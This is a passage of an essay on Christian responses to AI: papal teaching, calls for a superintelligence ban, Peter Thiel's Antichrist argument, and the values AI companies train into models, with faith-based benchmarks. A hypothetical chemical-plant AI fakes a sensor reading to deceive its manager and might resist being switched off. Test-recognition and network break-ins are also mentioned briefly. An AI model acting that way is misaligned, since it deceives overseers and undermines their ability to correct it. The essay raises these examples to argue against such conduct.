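He adds in paragraph 71 that large technology companies, not the state, hold the highest level of power in the digital world. They already make decisions for billions of people who have no say in them. This weakens the contrast between local freedom and distant control, because a few executives currently decide how much danger Toronto and everywhere else must accept. A treaty would move part of that power to governments, at least some of which voters can remove.

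Earlier popes had considered the problem too. In *Pacem in Terris* (1963), John XXIII called for a worldwide public authority, which nations would have to set up by agreement, not by force. Benedict XVI repeated the call in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009). He also warned of "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature" and proposed guarding against it through subsidiarity, which divides authority among several levels.

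Dividing authority can weaken enforcement. An agency strong enough to stop the United States or China could overrule anybody, while a weaker one might be useless when it mattered most. The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons falls between these. Its inspectors can enter factories and report what they find, but it has no army, and governments decide what to do about violations. This keeps power dispersed, but a determined superpower can defy it. If building a dangerous AI someday takes only a roomful of computers, inspectors will have to watch far more people, and their work will be much harder to reconcile with subsidiarity.

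### Stopping before superintelligence

On 23 October 2025, at a summit in Rome hosted by the American Security Foundation, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a statement demanding that nobody develop superintelligence until people agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". They called this a "collective moral red line". A day earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a similar demand, with Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories.

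Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* names several people who signed in Rome:

| Signatory | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Walter Kim | National Association of Evangelicals |
| Johnnie Moore | Congress of Christian Leaders |
| Gabriel Salguero | National Latino Evangelical Coalition |
| Kristine Torjesen | BioLogos, a Christian organisation for faith and science |
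| Micah Goodman | Shalom Hartman Institute |
| David Bashevkin, a rabbi | 18Forty |

They based their demand on the belief that God made people in his image and gave them responsibility for the world. They thought AI could serve humanity only if it remained a tool, and warned against worshipping it "no matter its achievements". Torjesen gave her own reasons in a separate article, citing the commands to love one's neighbour, protect "the least of these" and care for creation. She supports the red line but also believes that AI can help to overcome major health and environmental problems if people use it responsibly.

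Requiring safety and control is a form of due care, which a utilitarian could accept as a sensible precaution. Requiring public support is more distinctive, because a utilitarian would see public opposition as a drawback, or as evidence that something was wrong, but could still approve of a system that would greatly benefit people who did not want it. The signatories would not approve of such a system, and their position fits the Christian view that nobody may risk other people's lives without the authority to do so. Public support alone would not be enough, since a majority may want something unjust, and voters in rich countries cannot accept a danger on behalf of a farmer in Malawi. The signatories avoid part of this problem by also requiring safety and control, so public support could not justify an unsafe system.

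The signatories' line is hard to locate in practice because they define superintelligence by its abilities, which a system can display only after somebody has built it. Governments would need an earlier limit, such as a rule that no AI may design its own successor without human review. They would also have to decide whose agreement counts when the signatories write that "we agree" it is safe. An AI company's board could not count, and neither could a panel of scientists the company pays.

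Enforcement is a harder problem. If only the most careful companies stop, the others will continue, and the race argument applies again. A red line therefore depends on something like the institutions Leo wants, and those institutions would need a definite rule to enforce, which he has not given them. A Christian could reasonably support both a red line and an international inspectorate to check that companies keep to it, although Thiel fears this combination.

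### Speeding up for the sick and the poor

Christians also have reasons to want AI sooner. Jesus spent much of his ministry healing people, and the church has run hospitals since the fourth century. In one of his parables, a master condemns a servant who was afraid to risk the master's money and buried it (Matthew 25:14–30). A Christian doctor whose patients are dying of a disease that AI could help to cure may see delaying AI as a similar failure.

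In an earlier essay, "Against Edenism" (2015), Thiel gave this hope a religious basis. The Public Intellectuals Project's *Godly Capitalism and The Movement to Order* quotes his view that Jewish and Christian optimism goes further than the Enlightenment's because it holds that the forces of chaos and nature "can and will be mastered". Leo is less confident that these forces can be mastered, but he agrees that medicine and knowledge matter. In October he repeated his encyclical's statement that justice now includes access to the benefits of innovation, such as medical care.

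This is a strong argument for getting medical AI to patients quickly but a weaker one for superintelligence, because the red line would still let a rural clinic use AI to read X-rays and a laboratory use it to design a malaria drug. People would die because of the red line only if some cures needed superintelligence. Even then, due care would come first, as in the invented case of the company that could wait ten years. The company would be risking lives that nobody had entrusted to it, unlike the servants in the parable, who traded with money their master had given them for that purpose.

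The economic argument is similar. Growth has lifted many people out of poverty, and a Christian who cares about the poor should want more of it. But faster AI development will help the poor only if they share in the gains, and Leo warns in paragraph 108 that AI tends to increase the power of people who are already rich.

### Thiel's argument about the Antichrist

Thiel's best-known argument is about tyranny. He co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, and he repeated them near the Vatican in March 2026. Bove (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". According to the National Catholic Reporter, the Catholic universities first associated with the event later denied any official involvement.

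Only the letters of John in the Bible use the word "antichrist", and they apply it to people who deny Christ. Later Christians combined these people with the tyrants and beasts of Daniel, Paul's letters and Revelation to form a single evil ruler at the end of history. Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe follow this ruler through fiction in *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay in First Things, an American religious journal. They begin with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) and end with the Japanese comic *One Piece*. Together with Thiel's lectures and interviews, the essay contains an argument in six steps:

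1. The Bible foretells a final tyrant who will rule the whole world and will look good enough to "deceive the very elect".
2. Nobody could rule the world without modern technology, since oceans cover most of it.
3. Bacon expected people to welcome a scientific empire because it offered health and plenty. Since the invention of nuclear weapons, fear has been the better way to win support for one. A 1946 film, *One World or None?*, told its viewers that worldwide control of atomic energy was a matter of life and death.
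4. AI, climate change and engineered diseases now cause the same kind of fear.
5. People who demand worldwide controls because of these dangers are therefore helping to build the state that the Antichrist would rule, whatever they intend.
6. Christians should refuse to choose between the Antichrist and Armageddon, the final catastrophe, and should pray for "new miracles, new technologies".

The authors illustrate the third step with *Watchmen*, a 1980s comic in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion, kills millions of people and frightens the superpowers into forming a world government. In a 2024 interview quoted by Seen & Unseen, Thiel said more simply that if the Antichrist came to power, it would be by "talking about Armageddon all the time". In the fifth step he names the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he regards as the Antichrist's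 unwitting "legionnaires", according to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his "Antichrist" theory* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* lists runaway AI among the threats Thiel considers real. He thinks people are so afraid of these threats that they will accept something worse.

The fifth step is the weakest, because governments can control a technology together without forming a world state. In the first essay, Thiel and Wolfe present John F. Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963 as a revival of the "one world" project. Kennedy also used the speech to announce talks on nuclear testing. Two months later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that ended their tests in the atmosphere, and all three remained as independent as before. Thiel and Wolfe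 are right to suspect that the choice in the 1946 film was false, but it was false partly because countries could make the sort of limited agreement that AI safety advocates now want.

The sixth step doesn't offer a policy. A government that has to decide whether a laboratory may train its next model can't answer "neither", because doing nothing in the hope of a miracle leaves the decision to the laboratory.

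The biblical evidence is also doubtful. Thiel takes "peace and safety", from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, as the Antichrist's slogan, but Paul doesn't mention the Antichrist in that passage. He describes people who think they are secure just before disaster strikes. This is a poor description of researchers who warn that AI may kill everyone, and would better fit an executive who says there is nothing to worry about.

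In their second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist" (July 2026), Thiel and Wolfe appeal to Benedict XVI. Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) reproduces a long extract, in which they argue that Benedict privately believed he was living at the end of time. They point to his repeated references to a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a humanitarian who brings world peace. They also suggest that Benedict saw signs of this figure in his former colleague Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic. Benedict took the Antichrist seriously, but he also publicly called for a world political authority in an encyclical. The encyclical is much better evidence of his views on global government than a hint about Küng. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism*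 (2026) also concludes that Thiel misunderstands Benedict.

### The restrainer

If a final tyrant is coming, Christians may wonder what is holding him back. In 2 Thessalonians 2, Paul says the end has not yet arrived, because a "man of lawlessness" must appear first and something is restraining him. Paul's Greek word for the restrainer is *katechon*, which he uses once for a thing and once for a person. He does not explain it, since he had already told the Thessalonians what he meant.

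Nobody since has known for certain what Paul meant by the restrainer. Tertullian thought it was the Roman state, which would explain why the Christians who prayed for the end to be delayed also prayed for the empire. Augustine admitted that he had no idea. The Roman reading became harder to defend after the empire fell and no Antichrist followed, though some Christians said that later empires had taken Rome's place.

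The German jurist Carl Schmitt revived the idea in the twentieth century. He believed that some power had filled this role in every age, and he feared a unified world in which all real political conflict had ended. That fear did not stop him from supporting a tyrant in his own country. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended Hitler's murder of his opponents the following year.

Thiel takes a good deal from Schmitt, and has described the United States as a natural candidate both for the restrainer and for the Antichrist. This ambiguity is a problem for the whole idea, because any power strong enough to prevent a world empire is strong enough to become one. Chua-Eoan (2026), in *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Tour Steps onto the Pope's Turf*, finds a similar paradox in Thiel, who fears a global empire that suppresses freedom but favours a technological system to restrain evil. An AI safety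 campaigner could also claim the role of restrainer, since a treaty that held back superintelligence would literally be one. Paul doesn't say who the restrainer is, so his text supports that claim no better than Thiel's.

### The replies of Benanti, Spadaro and Palaver

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who has advised Popes Francis and Leo on AI, responded to the Rome lectures in political terms. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) reports that he likened Thiel's plan to a theological regime change. Thiel seems to mean Benanti when he complains in the second essay that a priest who had not attended the lectures publicly wondered whether to burn him for heresy. By Thiel's account, this was only a political heresy against the liberal consensus.

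Benanti's comparison usefully draws attention to the political order that Thiel wants to weaken, but it is incomplete as an objection to the theology. The Catholic Church rejected much of liberalism in the nineteenth century, so a Christian can disagree with the liberal consensus without misreading the Bible.

Antonio Spadaro, an Italian Jesuit, writes in *Peter Thiel in Rome* (2026) that the place to start is the slippage "from capital to sacred text", by which Thiel, a technology investor, becomes an interpreter of the Apocalypse. His subtitle calls the Apocalypse a strategy. Lichtenberg develops a similar suspicion in more detail, arguing that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him and that Palantir's business depends on governments leaving surveillance technology largely alone.

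The suspicion about Thiel's motives is fair, but it is only a reason to check the argument carefully, as is the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate danger to raise their share price. Lichtenberg's other objection is better because it does not depend on those motives. He objects that if the people who want to regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss with them whether a particular rule is well designed.

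The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver knows the ideas behind the lectures unusually well. Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's thought. Palaver had criticised Schmitt's use of the restrainer long before the lectures, notably in *Hobbes and the Katechon* (1995). He and Thiel both learned from the French thinker René Girard, who taught Thiel at Stanford. Girard argued that communities keep the peace by uniting against a victim whom they blame for their troubles, and that the death of the innocent Jesus exposed this practice as unjust. Palaver thinks a restrainer in Schmitt's sense still relies on this practice, and so has violence within it even as it holds violence back.

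Palaver's criticism of Schmitt applies to Thiel too. A movement that defines itself against the Antichrist's legionnaires needs people to label that way, and Thunberg and Yudkowsky are now among them. Leo makes a related point in paragraph 202 of his encyclical, where he criticises reducing complex issues to "friend or foe". Palaver's criticism relies on a premise Thiel accepts, Girard's account of how crowds choose their victims. However, we would still need a way to prevent a world tyranny if somebody really is building one.

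### What is sound in the fear of tyranny

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine that obtained recordings of the first lectures, presented them as a warning against government overreach and a one-world state. People can assess that warning without relying on prophecy, and much of it is right. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. A world government would also be harder to escape than any earlier tyranny, because refugees would have no other country to flee to, whereas those from Nazi Germany could flee to New York.

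The proposals Thiel fears are real. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered a world in which everyone wears a surveillance device, because some future invention might let a single person destroy civilisation. He treated this as something survival might require, though he did not simply recommend it.

The sound part of the worry gives Christians some questions to ask about any AI treaty:

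- Does it cover only the most dangerous systems?
- Does it lapse unless governments renew it?
- Can a company or citizen challenge the inspectors in an independent court?
- Do different people make the rules, carry out the inspections and punish violations?

A treaty that fails these tests needs rewriting, even if its drafters mean well. A race without a treaty can also end in tyranny, because the first company or government to control a superintelligence might gain power over everyone else. Thiel's argument makes this danger hard to notice because he looks for the tyrant among the regulators.

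### Tyranny and extinction on one scale

A utilitarian would try to compare the two dangers directly. Let a free human future be worth 100, extinction 0, and a permanent tyranny *T*, which could be negative if life under it were worse than nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that without a treaty the chance of extinction is 10 percent and the chance of permanent tyranny is 2 percent. A treaty would change these to 4 and 7 percent. The expected values are then

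without a treaty: 0.88 × 100 + 0.02 × *T*

with a treaty: 0.89 × 100 + 0.07 × *T*

The treaty is better whenever *T* is above −20.

| Value of permanent tyranny (*T*) | Without a treaty | With a treaty | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89 | 92.5 | Treaty |
| 0, no better than extinction | 88 | 89 | Treaty |
| −50, far worse than extinction | 87 | 85.5 | No treaty |

On these figures, an opponent of the treaty has to believe that life under the tyranny would be considerably worse than no human life at all. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested in 2008 that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The result also depends on how much the treaty adds to the risk of tyranny. If it raised that risk to 12 percent instead of 7, the treaty would be the better choice only when *T* was above 40.

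A longtermist would care a great deal whether the tyranny was permanent. A dictatorship that lasted a century would hardly affect the total value of a billion-year future, so a longtermist could excuse one that saved humanity. A Christian would object to treating the people who lived under it as so small a part of that total.

Christians have their own reasons to deny that tyranny is worse than extinction. People under a dictator keep their dignity and can still love one another, raise children and pray. Many Christians kept their faith under Soviet rule. Nobody who values those lives could say it would have been better if they had all died.

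A believer who accepts the prophecy has a deeper worry that the Antichrist would lead people away from God, and Christians believe that losing one's soul is worse than dying. But this danger does not justify risking every human life, because even a tyrant who punishes people for their faith cannot take it from them. Jesus told his followers not to fear those who kill the body but cannot kill the soul (Matthew 10:28), and persecuted Christians have relied on that promise for centuries.

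### Reading one's opponents into prophecy

The error in this debate is to identify one's political opponents with figures in biblical prophecy. Thiel and Wolfe list earlier suspects for the Antichrist, including Muhammad, several popes, Peter the Great, Napoleon and Franklin D. Roosevelt. Seen & Unseen describes how Britain's rulers cast Napoleon as the Antichrist and their own country as the new Israel when they were worried about unrest at home. All these identifications suited the people who made them, and none of the suspects brought about the end of the world.

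People who make this mistake usually apply the prophecy's condemnation to someone they already opposed. Thiel had argued against regulation on economic and political grounds for decades before he connected it with the Antichrist. They also tend to treat good behaviour as evidence of guilt. If the Antichrist is supposed to look kind and talk about safety, a regulator cannot prove her innocence by being kind and talking about safety, or by being cruel.

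A Christian who calls Thiel the Antichrist makes the same mistake, with no better evidence than Thiel has. In Solovyov's story, which Lichtenberg retells, a church elder exposes the Antichrist by asking what he believes about Christ. The question follows the letters of John, where an antichrist is someone who denies that Jesus is the Christ. By that test, supporting or opposing a treaty on AI doesn't make someone an antichrist.

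Readers can test an argument by removing the biblical names and seeing what reasons remain. The concern that inspectors who can enter a data centre without a warrant may abuse their power is still a good reason to require warrants. Calling people who want inspections "the Antichrist's legionnaires" expresses opposition to inspections but gives no reason for it.

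## Choosing the morality that AI systems are trained to follow

Even if governments banned superintelligence, companies would keep training less powerful systems, and someone would still have to decide how they should behave. Alignment research cannot settle this, because it takes the makers' intentions as given. An engineer can train a chatbot to talk a dying man out of assisted suicide or to help him arrange it, and she can measure how reliably it does either, but she cannot learn from those measurements which to choose.

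In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is. Suppose a company trained a chatbot that gave wiser advice than most priests. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* notes that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a few employees would be choosing moral guidance for all of them, and could change it overnight. A utilitarian would object if the change made people worse off, but Leo's objection applies even while the advice is good, because the people who receive it have no say in it.

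He does not conclude that developers should leave morality out. In paragraph 111, he describes innovation as a way of sharing in God's act of creation and also discusses the duties of developers. At the end of paragraph 198, in his discussion of weapons, he accepts that instilling values in AI is still worthwhile. These positions are compatible, because someone can think developers have too much power over AI and still want it to have good values.

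### Welfare, rules and judgment

Developers start with a model that has learned from a vast amount of human writing, then reinforce some of its patterns and discourage others. They could aim for an AI that maximises welfare, one that obeys fixed rules, or one that shows practised good judgment.

Suppose an AI helps run a chemical plant. It estimates a 20 percent chance that a tank will burst and kill 500 people in the next village. The manager thinks the sensor is faulty and refuses to shut the plant down. The AI could change his mind by displaying a false reading from a second sensor.

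An AI trained to maximise welfare would compare expected deaths. If it is honest and the manager still refuses, the expected deaths are 0.2 × 500 = 100. Lying could also lead to deaths, because operators who discovered the trick might ignore a genuine alarm later. If the AI puts those at 30 expected deaths, it lies. If the chance of a burst were only 5 percent, honesty would lead to 25 expected deaths and the AI would tell the truth. The manager therefore cannot trust any reading without knowing the AI's estimates, and he has to get those from the AI. By the same reasoning, the AI might resist being switched off whenever it calculated that it would do more good by running. Many utilitarians would for that reason reject welfare maximisation as a training target, and would train the AI in whatever rules or habits had the best results.

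An AI with a fixed rule against deceiving users would not fake the reading. Its behaviour is easier to predict and inspect, but rules cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. The AI could obey this rule and still mention the tank only on page 40 of the nightly report, where the manager would never see it. An AI that simply obeys rules would also follow a dictator's rules as faithfully as anyone else's.

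An AI trained in good judgment would have learned from many examples what an honest and careful operator does. It would tell the manager plainly that 500 people might die and ask him to send someone to check the tank. If its makers had given it the authority, it would also call the safety officer. But judgment is hard to inspect, and a capable system might reason its way to an exception.

Christians have good reason to prefer that AI systems use judgment within a few firm prohibitions. This resembles the traditional account of prudence as finding the right means to a good end, which can never include murder. Christians disagree about whether a person may lie to save a life, but even those who think so should hesitate to let an AI do the same. People have to be able to correct these systems, and they may be unable to tell an AI that deceives them for their own good from one that deceives them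 for another reason.

AI companies already take different approaches. According to the Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, OpenAI relies on a specification and a set of adjustable personalities. Anthropic asks what kind of character its model, Claude, should have, though there are also some things Claude must always refuse to do. Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have in a document called Claude's constitution, and trains Claude to criticise and revise its own answers against them.

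At a conference in Rome in March 2026, Father Jean Gové, who coordinates a Vatican research group on AI, read aloud parts of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OSV News' *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* reports that his audience of Thomists, followers of Aquinas, laughed. Anthropic wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" but declines to define those words. Gové objected that this leaves Claude with "no hierarchy of goods" and no final end for good actions to serve. Claude needs some way to rank goods when, for example, a user wants comfort and the truth would hurt. *EudAImonia* (Rusnak and Seals, 2024) looks to Christian virtue ethics for guidance on AI, but the highest good in that tradition is union with God, which many Claude users do not accept.

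### Whether a machine can be virtuous

The Dominican priest Alejandro Crosthwaite told the same conference that "virtue is not correct output." He said virtue belongs to an agent who reasons rightly and determines its own actions, whereas a language model predicts text from statistical patterns and has no will. On this view, conscience also requires a person, because only a person can answer for a judgment, so a chatbot that declines to lie is not exercising conscience.

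Schuurman also denies that AI can be a moral agent, but argues that it can behave in accordance with virtue. He calls this "virtue-by-proxy", because virtuous programmers design the system to imitate their own virtues. The system may imitate virtue poorly if its programmers are greedy or in a hurry.

Some evidence makes it somewhat harder to deny that a machine could have virtues. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the internal structure of its models, says his team has found states in them that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and that he does not know what this means. Christians who think a machine might one day become a self should also leave open whether it could have virtues, though a state that works like fear does not prove that a machine has a will or a conscience.

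Developers can test only a model's behaviour, which limits what they can know about its safety. A model that passes all of 1,000 tests could still have a failure rate of about 0.3 percent, since a model that failed that often would pass them all about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a 0.3 percent failure rate, a million similar decisions a day would include about 3,000 failures. The calculation assumes that the real decisions resemble the tests, which is doubtful for a system that can recognise tests.

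We know other people's virtue only through their behaviour too, but we have long experience of how human character holds up under strain, and much less of how a model's does. The evidence so far is mixed. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test, VirtueBench, in which models could identify the virtuous choice in the abstract but made it far less often when it had drawbacks, and were weakest on courage.

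In their test, Kadous and colleagues had a Catholic user ask OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about assisted dying for a father with pancreatic cancer. The model explained why the church rejects it and recommended palliative care and a priest. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, it said the father's choice would carry "very great weight" if he met certain conditions. The score fell from +1 to −1, the largest drop possible. The model did not help a Catholic who wanted support in remaining faithful under stress, although one could defend it for answering the question it was asked.

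Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes an attempt to make Claude's good behaviour more stable. Scholars of neuroscience and character had told the company that a mentor can act as an external conscience. Its researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before consequential actions, and its rate of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. The researchers do not yet know how much of the effect came from the tool's reminder and how much from pausing to call it.

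This result is useful even if Claude has no conscience, because villagers near the chemical plant need the AI to be honest either way. Gové likewise said he hoped that Anthropic's guidelines would make Claude "a safer tool". But a Christian who believes that a machine only behaves virtuously, without being virtuous, cannot rely on its character in a situation nobody has tested. Its makers still need to be able to stop it, and people still have to make the lethal decisions.

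Those people also need good judgment of their own. Crosthwaite warned that people's prudence weakens when they let AI exercise it for them. The Cosmos Institute's writer asked Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, whether Claude leaves its users better able to think without it. Clark said the company had not measured this.

### Meetings between AI companies and Christians

In late March 2026, about 15 Christian leaders and scholars met Anthropic's researchers in San Francisco. One of them, Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, said they discussed what it means to give someone "moral formation" (Business Report, 2026). They also asked whether a chatbot could be a child of God. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants. By 19 May, Anthropic had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural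 groups. It said it did not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview and was interested in what the groups knew about how good character forms.

On 25 May Olah spoke at the Vatican when Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas*. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) notes that Leo was the first pope to present an encyclical in person, and describes Olah as an atheist. In his speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, he admitted that every leading laboratory, including his own, works under "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He asked the church to help share AI's gains with the world's poor, decide what human flourishing would look like, and discern what AI models are. He also said that choosing a model's character is a question for religion,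 philosophy and society more than for computer science.

### The charge of moral cover

Critics suspect that such meetings let a company benefit from the churches' reputation. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a ‘Child of God’?*, some Christians at the March meeting first wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, because it was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Green found the staff sincere, and told Scientific American that religious thinkers would quickly have noticed if they were not. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts that it makes sense to ask whether executives mean what they say. She would look instead at what they do and the incentives their business creates.

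Véliz has the better test, because even a sincere company can benefit from a photograph with the pope. Green himself said that the meeting he attended left "a question of what do we do with this information". Church leaders can make the contact less useful as cover by publishing their advice and asking the company to say what it changed. They can also keep criticising the company. Olah had asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend", and Leo did criticise the company at the presentation, where he said that AI needed to be disarmed.

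But consultation does not answer Leo's objection in paragraph 107. The fifteen Christians consulted in San Francisco are still a small group, and Anthropic may ignore them. It would help more if companies had to publish the values they train into their models and answer public objections, and if regulators could enforce some limits. Churches could ask for this without seeking seats on company boards.

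### Tests of models on Christian ethics

Christians have also begun to test what models tell people. The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, had seven scholars assess seven models' answers to seven of the most-googled questions about Christianity. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026), two models nudged users towards Christianity, two nudged them away, and three gave pluralist answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave the most orthodox answers. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* quotes its answer that many scholars consider the resurrection highly probable, whereas a model from Meta answered that there was limited evidence either way. The benchmark tests doctrine, and seven questions are too few to show much about a model's ethics.

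Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, used 807 questions on seven areas of life. AI judges scored 20 models by a general standard of flourishing and then by a Christian one. The average fell from 78 out of 100 to 61, and every model did worse. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) repeated the exercise in June with 36 models:

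| Area of life | General score | Christian score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Happiness | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 59 | 15 |
| Finances | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| Relationships | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Character | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Health | 81 | 75 | 6 |

The drop partly reflects what the judges were told to reward. In one example, a user asks how to forgive a friend. An answer that recommends forgiveness because it helps the person who forgives gets a low Christian score, while one that cites Ephesians and suggests prayer gets a high one. The difference in motive matters to Christians. But Jesus also praised a Samaritan who helped a stranger without explaining his theology, and the test might give a low score to an answer that helps a user in the same way.

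Another reason for caution is that the judges were OpenAI models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 family had the smallest drops. GPT-5.2's score by the Christian standard also rose from 66 in December to 78 in June, which suggests that the test or the model is unstable. Gloo has a commercial interest in the result, since it builds AI tools for religious organisations (Axios, *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values*, 2026) and says its own Christian-trained models beat others by more than 30 points on faith.

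FaithfulBench is more demanding because the user argues back. Kadous and colleagues wrote 555 dilemmas for eight traditions, including 76 for Catholics, 106 for Eastern Christians and 36 for Protestants. They tested five models on each dilemma, giving them no information about the user's faith, one line about it, or a one-page guide to it. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (in keeping with it). With no information, the average score for Catholics and Sunni Muslims together was −0.03. One line raised it to 0.40 and the guide to 0.71. The models evidently had a good deal of information about these faiths but did not use it until prompted.

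None of these tests measures whether a model would deceive its makers or escape their control. A model could give a Catholic excellent advice about a vow and still break into a company's network to finish a task, so a high score is not evidence that the model is safe.

### Whether a Christian target is unfair

An atheist in Oslo or a Muslim in Jakarta may reasonably object if their chatbot follows the Catechism. Under the Golden Rule, a Christian who would not want a company to train every model in atheism has to take their objections seriously.

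One reply is that the existing models are not neutral either. Skytland and colleagues call the models' default "Procedural Secularism", which avoids religious commitments and puts individual choice and well-being first. When Kadous and colleagues read the failures, they noticed a similar tendency to treat guilt as a feeling to relieve and a vow as something to renegotiate. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tested 27 models on 150 everyday ethical questions and found that they mentioned religion less than people expected, especially on practical matters such as grief and marriage. These tendencies may suit the atheist in Oslo, but they still reflect a particular view of how to live.

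This reply shows that every target favours someone, but it does not justify favouring Christians. It would also be hard to decide which Christians to favour. Kadous and colleagues compared the advice of seven Protestant traditions on 50 ordinary questions. The traditions disagreed in substance on 16 percent of them, including questions about the use of force, and the researchers left those questions out of the test.

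A fairer solution is to let users say what they believe and have the model advise them accordingly. At the launch of a cross-faith AI test, Gerrit Gong, a Latter-day Saint leader, asked for AI to portray every faith accurately and respectfully (Baylor University, *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*). Christians can support this for other faiths for the same reason they want it for their own.

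An AI should keep to some moral limits whatever its user believes. It should not help a man who says that his religion requires him to poison his neighbours, and an AI at a chemical plant should not deceive a manager of any faith. Christians can defend these limits to atheists by appealing to natural law.

### Taking good answers for good character

Evidence that a model is safe should come from how it behaves when someone presses it or when it has access to real systems. People make a mistake when they rely instead on a moving answer it gave about human dignity. It also helps to ask who could overrule the model if its values turned out to be wrong. If the only answer is that its values are good, nobody has prepared for that situation.
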